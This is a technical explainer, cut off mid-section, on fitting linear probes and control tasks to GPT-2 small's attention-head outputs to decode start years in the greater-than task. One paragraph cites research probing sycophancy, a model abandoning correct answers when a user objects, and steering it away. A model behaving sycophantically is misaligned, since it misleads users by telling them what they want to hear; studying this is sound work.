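# Linear probes for year information in transformers: control tasks and the question of use

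## The question a year probe answers

The language model GPT-2 small completes the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number larger than 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran many prompts of this pattern through the model, and its top prediction was a valid end year every time. OpenAI trained the model only to predict the next piece of text, so nobody taught it to compare dates. The model predicts the end year four words after the 32, so information about the start year has to reach that position. The obvious hypothesis is that some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, carry it there.

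Researchers usually first check such a hypothesis with a linear probe, which is a linear regression or linear classifier fitted to the numbers inside a model to predict some property of the input, here the start year. If the probe can predict the year from the output of one attention head, on prompts not used to fit it, then the year is decodable from that head. It is harder to determine what this implies about how GPT-2 arrives at its answer.

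### Inside GPT-2 small

Like other transformers, GPT-2 works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, the method that produced GPT-2's vocabulary, gives frequent strings their own token and leaves rarer ones in pieces. The string "1732" is rare enough that GPT-2 splits it into 17 and 32, which conveniently gives the last two digits of the start year (YY) their own token position. The prompt ends after a second 17, so the next token should be the last two digits of the end year.

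The model starts by looking up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, the token's embedding. Twelve layers then add to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP contributes. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. All the vectors that it computes on the way are its activations, and they are the raw material of a probe.

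An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) takes the vector at one position, passes it through two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, and adds the result back at the same position. It has no access to the rest of the text. Attention heads do, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, accordingly describe them as movers of information, which read from the residual stream of one token and write to that of another. At each position a head goes through these steps:

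1. It multiplies the residual-stream vector at every position so far by a matrix, which gives a shorter "value" vector for each (64 numbers in GPT-2 small).
2. It assigns each of those positions a weight, depending on how well the position matches what the head looks for from where it stands.
3. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights.
4. It multiplies the sum by a second matrix, which brings it back to 768 numbers.

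An attention head's output is the vector the head computes at one token position, before the model adds that vector to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work in parallel and that their outputs add up, so it is reasonable to study one head at a time and ask what its output contains.

### The year-span task

Hanna and colleagues generated their prompts from the template "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". They took 120 nouns for things that can have a duration (war, dynasty, pilgrimage) from FrameNet, a database of English word meanings. The century XX runs from 11 to 17 and the start year YY from 02 to 98, so YY has 97 possible values.

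These limits are due to GPT-2's tokenizer, which has single tokens for the most common years, including multiples of 100 and the years of the twentieth century. In ordinary text, 1700 is therefore always one token, never 17 followed by 00. Training doesn't teach the model to predict 00 after 17, however well it handles dates, so Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining years of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. Removing 00, 01 and 99 leaves 97 start years.

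Seven centuries with 97 start years each make at most 679 years, but the description of the 10,000 prompts for the main evaluation gives 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. The difference hardly matters for GPT-2's behaviour, but anyone who rebuilds the dataset for a probe should recount the years, because the number of distinct years determines how much there is for the probe to memorize.

To score the model, Hanna and colleagues add up the probability it gives to all the valid end years and subtract the probability it gives to the invalid ones:

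$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

This probability difference runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3%. Since the probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, valid years must receive between about 82% and 91% of the total probability on average.

A model could get a perfect probability difference without using the start year, by always predicting 99. Hanna and colleagues therefore also report the cutoff sharpness, $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$, which compares the year just after the start year with the year just before it. For a model that always predicts 99, this is zero for nearly every start year. GPT-2 small averages 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2%. The average is small partly because the model spreads its probability over many valid years, and the large deviation shows that the jump is uneven. But when the predictions are averaged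 for each start year, the cutoff is clear and moves with YY. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because real wars and pilgrimages seldom last much longer.

So the prediction does depend on the start year. The last token of the prompt is 17 whether the war began in 1705 or in 1790, so its embedding contains no information about YY. The MLPs at that position cannot read from earlier positions. At least one attention head must therefore have moved information about the start year there, either directly or through the words in between. We can conclude this without a probe, but it is still unclear which of the 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) carry the information, in what form they carry it, and whether what a probe detects in a given head is what the rest of the model responds to.

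### Where probes come from

The name goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks without changing the networks themselves. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The practice had begun slightly earlier in language research. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur together) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers catalogued many kinds of information present in model activations between 2016 and 2019, but drawing conclusions from its presence still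 requires care. Researchers still use the method regularly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper on everyday reasoning in people and language models, fits linear probes to the outputs of attention heads at the last token of a prompt, where a year probe would also go, and uses them to predict how people respond to the same prompts.

A linear probe measures whether information is in a form that is easy to use. Alain and Bengio point out that a network cannot add information about its input, so each layer has at most as much as the layer before it. Yet in their experiments a linear classifier did better on the deeper layers. They explain this with the example of a lion photograph, shown once as a picture and once as a page of raw computer code. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help a person escape in time. In the case of a year probe, the prompt already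 contains the year 1732 in full. The probe tests whether a weighted sum of the entries in one particular vector can recover it.

In Belinkov's formal definition, a model $f$ computes an intermediate activation $f_l(x)$ on an input $x$, and a probe $g$ maps this activation to a property $z$. In the running example, $f$ is GPT-2 small, $x$ is a year-span prompt, $f_l(x)$ is the output of one head at the last position, and $z$ is the start year. The score depends on the probe and the examples used to fit and test it, as well as on the model, so a score such as 87.8 means very little without something to compare it with.

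### Three claims in one sentence

Writers may say that a head "represents the year" when a year probe does well on it. The phrase can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that a model represents the year can mean just that the year is decodable. Researchers test this by comparing the probe's score on new data with the score from guessing. The result depends heavily on how they split the data. If they split the year-span prompts at random, the probe may see the start year 32 with "war" in training and again with "dynasty" in the test. Keeping whole years out of the training set makes the test much harder. A poor score is less conclusive than a good one, since the vector could contain the year in a form that no linear function recovers.

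A stronger reading is that the model, not the probe, supplies the mapping to years. Suppose the head only copied a tag for the token 32, and the tags for different tokens were in no numerical order. The vector would then contain the year only in the sense that someone with the right table could look it up. A probe with enough free parameters can learn all 97 rows of that table from its training examples. It would score very well, but the knowledge of which tag goes with which year would be in the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe the general problem that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from an activation that loses no information about the input. Testing the stronger reading requires a comparison that keeps the activations and the probe the same and changes only the labels. Hewitt and Liang's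 control task does this by giving each type of input a random label, so that the probe can succeed only by memorizing.

The third thing people mean is that the model uses the year. Even a perfect probe with a perfect control is the wrong kind of evidence for this. As Belinkov points out, the researcher runs the model once to collect activations, and the model's own task plays no part after that. The probe may show that a vector carries information about the year, but not that anything later in the model depends on that information. Hanna and colleagues give this as their reason for relying on interventions, which they used to trace the heads and MLPs behind the greater-than behaviour.

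In an intervention, the researcher changes something inside the model and observes the effect on its output. Ablation removes a component's output, or one direction in it. Patching replaces an activation with the one the model computes on a different input. In the year-span task, the researcher can keep the prompt at 1732 but replace the head outputs at the last position with those for 1760. If the model uses these outputs to set the cutoff in its predicted end years, the cutoff should move from 32 towards 60. If the cutoff stays at 32, the outputs did not set it, however well a probe could read the year from them.

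GPT-2 could use the start year even if its heads did not order years numerically, so these claims do not form a hierarchy in which each includes the one below. Hanna and colleagues raise the possibility that their circuit works as a lookup table, in which the heads pass on which YY occurred and the MLPs raise the probability of the end years they have memorized for it. In that case the model would use the start year, but if a probe found a neat number line in the same head, the line would come from the probe's own training.

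*Pretty Linear Liars*, a 2026 paper on probes and interventions, distinguishes attributes that are "linearly decodable" from attributes that are "linearly causally operative", meaning that a change along some direction in the activations changes the model's answer. The paper fits probes for the birth years of named people in Meta's Llama-2-7B. It uses birth years because earlier studies had found numeric attributes like these to be both. If the probe's direction fails to steer the model, the problem is therefore in the probe, because a usable direction is known to exist.

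The birth-year task also differs from the year-span task on the question of what supplies the mapping, because its prompt doesn't contain the last two digits of the year. The prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", so there is no token such as 32 for a head to copy. If a probe can read the year from the activations at the end of the name, the information must come from what the model learned about the name in training. That could be knowledge of the person or only an association between names and periods.

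## Training a linear probe on attention-head outputs

Most of the work in training a year probe comes before the fitting, when the researcher decides which year to predict, which head and token to use, how to represent the year numerically, and how to split the prompts between fitting and testing. No published study seems to have trained a regression from the outputs of GPT-2's heads to the start year together with a control task. Doing so means combining methods that researchers have tried separately, mostly on larger models and on properties other than years.

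### Fixing the variable, the position and the head

A probe needs a label for every prompt, so the researcher must choose what "the year" means before collecting any activations. It can mean a year written in the prompt, such as 1732, or an unstated year tied to a person the prompt names, such as the year Dante died. It can also mean the year that the model treats as the present.

The current year is the hardest to determine. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured it in two ways. Their associative task uses prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compares the probability of a past-tense verb (was, were) with that of a present or future one (is, are, will). The associative current year is the first year for which the past tense is less probable. Their declarative task asks for the current year directly, in ten wordings,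 and averages the answers.

In 13 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the associative year differed from the end of the training data by only 0.85 years on average. The declarative year was much less stable. For the base version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years across the wordings, and it settled at 2023 only after fine-tuning on example conversations. After such fine-tuning, both tasks gave a year within one year of the end of the training data, so they appear to draw on the same knowledge.

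A model's declarative year, which it gives when asked directly, and its associative year, which its verb tenses imply, are probably separate. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream that controls verb tense. It is present at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22, and swapping in its value from a prompt with a different year changes the tense accordingly. They found no consistent location for the direct question, where the tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording. When they stated a different year in the system prompt, a fine-tuned OLMo2-1B gave that year as its declarative answer for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its associative year matched the target for only 1.7%. Editing the weights that link years to tenses moved the associative year to within six years of the target in all eight tests, while the declarative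 year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The labels for a "current year" probe would therefore need to specify which of the two years they refer to.

Even when the year appears in the prompt, it isn't certain which variable a probe decodes. The tense direction in OLMo2-7B also worked, in early layers, on four-digit numbers that weren't dates. Hanna and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, which uses much the same components when the prompt is about a price range from $17YY to $17. A successful start-year probe may therefore be a probe for two-digit numbers, and running it unchanged on the price prompts would be an easy way to check.

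In the running example, the variable is YY and the position is the last token of the prompt. Hanna and colleagues name seven heads that pass on the start year at this position: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the same seven for this task and adds 6.1. (One caption in the original paper refers to heads 7.11 and 8.10, which are in neither list and are probably a slip for 7.10 and 8.11.) Head 7.10 is a good place to start. The candidate heads depend on the variable as well as the model. For facts that change with the year, *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified heads 15.0 and 18.3 in Llama 2 by tracing circuits and ablating heads, without using a probe.

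### Choosing the activation

The probe can take a head's vector before or after the output matrix, which turns the head's 64 numbers back into 768. As *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) sets out, the 64 comes from dividing the model's width of 768 among the 12 heads of a layer. For a linear probe the choice makes little difference. Write the 64 numbers as a row vector $z$, the output matrix as $W_O$ and the weights of a probe on the 768 numbers as a column $u$. The probe then computes

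$$(zW_O)u = z(W_Ou)$$

and $W_Ou$ is just a list of 64 weights. So every linear probe on the longer vector is already a linear probe on the shorter one. The output matrix cannot add information, because its rank is at most 64, which means that all its outputs lie in a 64-dimensional slice of the larger space. The shorter vector is cheaper and leaves fewer weights to fit. Scores may still differ a little once the fit includes a penalty on large weights, since the output matrix stretches some directions more than others.

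Software often stores a layer's 12 head vectors, each with 64 entries, side by side as one vector of 768 entries. The residual stream has the same length, so the two are easy to confuse. Head 10 occupies entries 640 to 703, counting from zero.

At the last position after layer 7, the residual stream already combines the outputs of 96 heads and 8 MLPs. If a probe can predict the start year from this sum, the information has reached the position, but any of the 96 heads could have brought it. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared probes on the residual stream with probes on attention outputs for predicting grammatical forms such as tense and number. Both kinds of probe did well, though those on the residual stream were consistently better in the middle layers. The paper averages the outputs of all the heads in a layer, which is enough to compare attention with the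 whole stream but doesn't show what any single head contributes.

### Probing one head at a time

Most later work on single heads follows *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a study of truthfulness by Li, Patel and colleagues. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They turned it into 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer, ran each pair through Meta's LLaMA-7B, and saved every head's vector at the last token, before the output matrix. For each head, they trained a separate linear classifier on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

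That accuracy is too far above chance to be explained by luck in selecting the best of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads. But the split was random over question-answer pairs, and each question has about seven answers, so most questions appeared in both the training and held-out sets. This problem is worse for a year probe, because the item repeated across the split is the year, which is the label itself.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, applied the method to a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, probes on the residual stream scored 99.6% and probes on the MLPs 97.3%, while only a small group of heads in the middle layers did well. They then shifted the activations along the directions the probes had found. Shifting the heads raised the model's accuracy after an objection from 42.6% to 53.6%.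 Shifting the residual stream raised it to only 46.9%, and shifting the MLPs lowered it to 39.6%. Probing each head separately was useful here because the near-perfect score on the residual stream did not identify the best place to intervene.

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) also keeps the basic design, training a classifier on each head's output at the final answer token to separate true answers from false ones. The regressions in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* are closer to a year probe in form. They use a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero and predict the response to each prompt from a fit that left that prompt out.

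A search over many heads also needs a rule for choosing the best one. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether an answer will be truthful before the model writes it, picks the best head in each layer by its score on the training data and only then scores the held-out data. Researchers who probe all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for year information should also choose heads by their training scores. If they pick the head with the best test score and report that same score, it will be partly due to luck.

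### Coding the target

The simplest target is the start year as a single number. The probe then has 64 weights and a constant, and it succeeds if the start years lie in order along some direction in the head's output. Predicting 33 when the true year is 32 counts as a small error, and the probe can give a sensible answer for a year absent from its training data.

Alternatively, the researcher can treat the 97 start years as 97 classes, as Li and Subramani do. Each example's target is a row with a 1 in the column for the right class and 0 everywhere else, and the column with the highest prediction is the probe's answer. On a GPT-2 head this requires 64 × 97 = 6,208 weights, not counting constants. The head doesn't have to encode the years in numerical order, so the probe can detect a head that merely passes on a distinct tag for each year. But if the right year is 32, an answer of 33 counts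 as just as wrong as 90. The probe also cannot learn the column for a year missing from the training set, so its accuracy on held-out years will be about zero however the head encodes them.

Predicting the tens and units digits separately, with ten classes for each, is a compromise. A probe trained on 35 and 72 could then get 32 right without having seen it. This makes most sense when the model's tokenizer splits years into pieces, as OLMo2's splits 2002 into 200 and 2. GPT-2 small receives 32 as a single token, so there is no particular reason to expect its heads to separate the 3 from the 2.

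For the running case, the single number is the best first choice, because it has the fewest weights and still works on unseen years. However, it assumes that years lie along a straight line, and language models seem to arrange them along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes historical years as a smooth one-dimensional manifold, which is a line that may bend. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports a similar curve for the twentieth-century years in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, after isolating the year-related part of the activations. The points wound through several dimensions, but following the curve from 1900 gave nearly the true order of the years, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

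How much accuracy a linear readout loses depends on how far the curve bends. Modell and colleagues note that a linear readout can still recover the value from an arc if one of the arc's coordinates grows in proportion to the value. If the years were evenly spaced around half a circle, the best linear readout would compress both ends of the range, but it would still put every year in the right order and explain 98.6% of the variance. Around a full circle, it would explain only 61% and confuse years on opposite sides. A head that encodes the year well can therefore get a mediocre score.

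One way to check for this is to fit a small nonlinear probe as well. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did so for the death years of historical figures in the residual stream of Llama-2-7B. The linear probe explained 78.5% of the variance and an MLP probe with 256 neurons explained 77.5%, so the nonlinear probe did no better. The probe in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) learns which functions of the year can be read off linearly while it learns its weights, instead of using a target fixed in advance. In Llama-2-7B, it recovers a curve for time.

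### Fitting the probe

With a numerical target, the usual method is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark write it as

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

where each row of $A$ is the activation for one prompt, $Y$ holds the years, $W$ holds the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term measures how far the predictions are from the true years. The second discourages the probe from using large weights to fit accidents of the training set. To get the constant, the researcher subtracts the training averages from $A$ and $Y$ before the fit and adds the average year back to the predictions.

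Suppose a head's output were a single number. Four training prompts have the start years 12, 32, 52 and 72, and the head outputs −2, −1, 0 and 3. The average year is 42, so the centred years are −30, −10, 10 and 30. The head's outputs already average zero. $A^TA$ is 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14, and $A^TY$ is 60 + 10 + 0 + 90 = 160. Without a penalty, the weight is 160/14, or about 11.4. With $\lambda = 2$, it is 160/(14 + 2) = 10, and the probe predicts 42 plus ten times the head's output. If the head outputs −1.8, 0.2 and 1.5 for three new prompts with the years 22, 42 and 62, the probe predicts 24, 44 and 57.

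A real probe does the same with 64 numbers per prompt. The effect of the penalty $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations, so it helps to standardise each entry first, using averages and standard deviations from the training prompts only. Li and Subramani set $\lambda$ to 0.01 throughout. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, this method fits the probe without one training example, predicts that example, and repeats this for all the others. It then keeps the value with the smallest error.

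Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation works well when every example is a different person. In the year-span data, leaving out one prompt about a war from 1732 still leaves about a hundred others with the start year 32, so the procedure tends to choose too weak a penalty for years the probe hasn't seen. If the aim is to predict unseen years, each fold has to leave out every prompt with a given start year.

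### Scoring the predictions

The most common score is R², the share of the variance in the years that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true year, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average year in the test set. R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always guesses the average, and negative for one that does worse than that. In the small example the errors are 2, 2 and 5 years, so R² is 1 − 33/800, or about 0.96.

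*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) averages a model's activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 and uses R² to measure how well a single linear readout recovers the year from those averages. This leaves 35 vectors per language and date format, each with far more than 35 entries. A regression without a penalty could fit such data perfectly even if the years were in random order, and only an R² on held-out years would reveal the overfitting.

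Mean absolute error is easier to picture because it is measured in years, and in the example it is 3 years. For comparison, always answering 50 gives an error of about 24 years if all 97 start years are equally common. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that absolute errors can mislead when the data are unevenly spread, because an error of 500 kilometres matters much more for a city on the American East Coast than for one in Siberia. Likewise, an error of 30 years in a death year matters more for a modern politician than for an ancient king. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also report a proximity error, the fraction of all items whose predictions fall closer to the true value than the prediction for the item itself. Random predictions get 0.5. The year-span prompts are spread almost evenly from 02 to 98, so absolute error is good enough for them.

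Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of values, not the distances between them. If the probe in the example had predicted 38, 42 and 46, the rank correlation would still be 1, but R² would drop to 0.36 and the mean error would rise to nearly 11 years. A high rank correlation with a low R² suggests that the head's output preserves the order of the years but the probe has the scale wrong, or that the years lie on a curve.

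### Splitting the prompts

A random-sentence split shuffles all the prompts and puts, say, 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. With 10,000 prompts, each start year has about 103, so every start year will appear in both sets. The test therefore shows only whether the probe works on new combinations of noun, century and start year.

Exact duplicate prompts have to be removed first. Hanna and colleagues drew the noun and the year of each prompt at random, and with 120 nouns and 679 to 768 possible years, between 500 and 600 of 10,000 prompts should repeat an earlier one. GPT-2 computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so if one copy of a prompt is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe is tested on an example it was trained on.

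For a held-out-year split, the researcher divides the start years before dividing the prompts:

1. List the 97 values of YY and deal them at random into five groups of 19 or 20.
2. Put every prompt whose YY is in one group into the test set, whatever its century. The years 1532 and 1732 share the token 32, so they must stay together.
3. Choose the penalty and fit the probe on the other four groups.
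4. Repeat until each group has been the test set once, and score all the predictions together.

Splitting the years at random makes the test fairly easy, because a held-out 33 will usually have 32 or 34 in the training set. Holding out a block such as 40 to 49 is harder, and holding out the lowest or highest years forces the probe to extrapolate. The lowest years may be a special case, because Hanna and colleagues found that 02 to 09 form their own cluster in GPT-2's static year embeddings. A probe that fails on them may still fit the other years well.

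Gurnee and Tegmark used blocks to test whether a model has only a separate marker for each century, in no order. A probe could build a timeline from such markers by assigning each one the right date, but it would have no date for a century missing from its training data. When they held out whole centuries of historical figures, the proximity error in Llama-2-7B rose only from 0.129 to 0.133. This is evidence against separate markers for centuries, though they point out that markers for periods with other boundaries could still explain the result.

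The number of held-out years limits how precise the score can be. A test set with 19 start years may contain 2,000 prompts, but it provides only 19 independent tests of whether the probe has learned the order. Even if none of the 144 heads encoded the order of the years, the best could still reach a rank correlation of about 0.6 on 19 years by chance. These are good reasons to pool the five groups, to compute error bars over years instead of prompts, and to choose the head without looking at the test years.

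### Two cheap checks

The first check is to run the same probe on a head that should have little to do with the task. Head 7.8 is convenient because Hanna and colleagues used it as a control and found no ordering by start year in its outputs, though they did find one in the outputs of 7.10. The two heads are in the same layer and their output vectors have the same length, so neither factor can explain a difference in score. A head can carry some information about the year without contributing to the answer, so a score above chance on 7.8 would not prove that something is wrong. But if 7.8 does as well as 7.10, the probe gives no reason to single out 7.10.

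A position before the year token gives a stricter test. The first 17 in the prompt comes before the start year's last two digits, and attention heads in GPT-2 can't read from later positions, so the activations at that 17 are exactly the same for 1705 and 1790. A probe for the start year should therefore fail there, with an R² of zero or slightly less. The check needs no extra runs of the model, only a second activation vector from each run.

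If the probe does better than chance at this position, the start year has leaked in through the data or the code. One likely cause is an error in the token position. Some nouns take up more than one token, which shifts every later token, so a fixed count from the start of the prompt will sometimes land on the 32. Counting from the end avoids this because the 32 is always the fifth token from the end and the first 17 is always the sixth. Another cause is a small dataset in which each noun occurs with only a few years, so the probe can predict the year from a noun such as "pilgrimage".

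The probe can also use the century to predict the start year. The 768 valid years in Hanna and colleagues' evaluation set come from nine centuries, and 768 is not divisible by nine, so the centuries cannot all have the same two-digit start years. If one century lacks many of its later years, the probe can learn to guess low whenever it detects that century. The effect is probably small, but it is also present at the last position, where the second 17 repeats the century. Using the same list of two-digit start years for every century removes it.

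## Building a control task for years

Suppose an attention head in GPT-2 small outputs one fixed vector for each start year, regardless of the noun and century, and these 97 vectors are in no meaningful order. A linear probe for the start year would still reach an R² of about 0.67 on this head and do just as well on new sentences. A control task measures how much of a probe's score could come from matching arbitrary vectors to years.

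### Why a head without any order can score 0.67

The earlier example with four training prompts shows the problem. The start years were 12, 32, 52 and 72, the head's outputs were −2, −1, 0 and 3, and the best straight line explains 91% of the variance in the years. If we reassign the four years to the four outputs in all 24 possible orders and fit a line each time, the average R² is exactly one third, even though most of these orders are meaningless.

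The head with 97 fixed vectors is a larger version of the same case. A researcher may collect 10,000 prompts, but they contain only 97 different vectors, with about 100 copies of each. The probe therefore fits 97 points with 64 weights and a constant. Let $y$ be the list of 97 labels after subtracting their average. Because the entries of $y$ add up to zero, $y$ lies in a space of 96 dimensions. Least squares projects $y$ onto the part of this space that the head's 64 numbers can reach, which has 64 dimensions if those numbers are linearly independent. R² is the fraction of $y$'s squared length that survives the projection. A random permutation of the years favours no direction, so on average each dimension gets 1/96 of the squared length. If $P$ is the projection, then

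$$E[R^2] = \frac{E\|Py\|^2}{\|y\|^2} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P)}{96} = \frac{64}{96} \approx 0.67$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(P)$, is the number of dimensions that $P$ keeps. The true order of the years is just one of the possible permutations. If the head's vectors have nothing to do with numerical order, the expected score for the real start years is also 0.67.

Splitting the sentences at random puts every start year in both the training and test sets, so the test set doesn't expose this kind of overfitting as it normally would. A test sentence with the start year 32 produces the same vector as the training sentences with that year, so the probe gives the same answer and gets the same score.

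With 96 or more independent features, the probe can fit any assignment of labels to the 97 years perfectly. An unpenalised probe on the residual stream, or on all 12 heads of a layer together, could therefore get an R² of 1 even when the year labels are shuffled at random.

A real head's output also varies with the noun and the century. If every start year has the same number of prompts, this variation and a penalty on large weights can lower the expected training score for permuted years but not raise it. The average score across permutations is therefore at most 0.67, but it could be much lower for a given head, so the researcher has to measure it.

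### Hewitt and Liang's construction

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang met the same problem when they probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, for parts of speech. The probe had to give each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can often find the right tag just by identifying the word.

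Hewitt and Liang's control task distinguishes a word type, such as "war", from its individual occurrences. It has two requirements, structure and randomness. Structure means that the type alone determines the label, so "war" has the same label in every sentence and the probe has something to learn. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently at random, so the probe has to memorize the labels and can't succeed by using real grammatical information.

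The control task otherwise uses the same activations and the same set of possible labels as the real task. Hewitt and Liang also drew the random tags in proportion to how often each tag occurs in real text, though they say the exact distribution isn't crucial. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Their results for the first layer of ELMo show how misleading accuracy can be on its own:

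| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the linear probe and the large MLP differ by only 0.1 points. On the control task, the MLP scores 21.6 points higher, so it could have reached 97.3 on the real task while relying much less on ELMo's grammatical information. The linear probe can also learn arbitrary tags, and got 71.2% of them right.

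Several ways of restricting the probe made it more selective. Reducing the MLP to 10 neurons raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped for parts of speech, presumably because memorizing thousands of words takes more examples than learning what nouns have in common. A well-chosen penalty on large weights helped too. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and neurons during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it didn't reliably make the MLPs more selective. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech.

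Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. The possible answers change with the length of the sentence, so the control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

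Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2) than on its second (96.6), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer is closer to the word embeddings, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe identified individual words more easily there and used their identities to guess their tags. The second layer may therefore represent parts of speech at least as well, despite its lower accuracy.

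Selectivity would be less useful for ranking GPT-2's heads by how well they encode the year. In the idealised case, every head with 64 independent outputs has the same expected control score, 0.67, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The control can reorder the heads only when a penalty or the variation between sentences makes the years easier to memorize from some heads than from others.

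### The same construction for start years

In the year-span task, the type is the YY token, and its control label is another start year. A single permutation of the 97 start years supplies all the labels:

1. Shuffle the list of start years from 02 to 98 once and pair it with the original list. For example, 32 might get the label 71, and 33 the label 08.
2. Give every prompt the label of its YY token, in the training set and the test set alike. The war from 1732 and the dynasty from 1532 both get 71.
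3. Fit a new probe on the same activations, with the same split and the same penalty, and score it on the test set.
4. Repeat with other permutations and average the scores.

The permutation differs slightly from Hewitt and Liang's independent draws, where two types can get the same label. With 97 independent draws from 97 years, about 37% of the years would never appear as labels. A permutation uses each year once, so the control labels have the same average and spread as the real ones. The permutation has to be random, because if the researcher added ten to every year instead, the labels would stay in order and the probe would do as well as before.

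The choice of type can make the same real score look far more impressive. If a researcher shuffled the labels among the 679 possible full years, so that 1532 and 1732 got different ones, the same argument as before would give an expected R² on the control task of at most 64/678, or about 0.09. The head and the real probe would be unchanged. The type should be whatever the head could plausibly be passing on as a tag, which for GPT-2 is the token 32 for both of these years.

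A permutation is useless as a control when the probe treats the 97 start years as 97 separate classes, because it only renames the classes. The control task is then equivalent to the real one, so the probe's selectivity is exactly zero even if the head encodes the years perfectly. The control works only if shuffling destroys structure in the labels, such as numerical order in a regression or the tens digit that 31 and 32 share.

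The same thing may explain a result from Li and Subramani, who ran word-level control tasks in their study of 25 models. Probes for inflection, such as tense and number, had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages. Probes for the lemma, the dictionary form of a word, had a selectivity near zero, and they conclude that retrieving a lemma "relies entirely on memorization". But a list of words and their lemmas is already close to a lookup table. "Walk" and "walked" share a lemma, but most unrelated words don't, so replacing the lemmas with arbitrary labels changes little. We should therefore expect a selectivity near zero from such a task, whatever the model does.

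### Selectivity and error reduction

For a regression, the usual definition of selectivity replaces accuracy with R²:

$$\text{selectivity} = R^2_{\text{real}} - R^2_{\text{control}}$$

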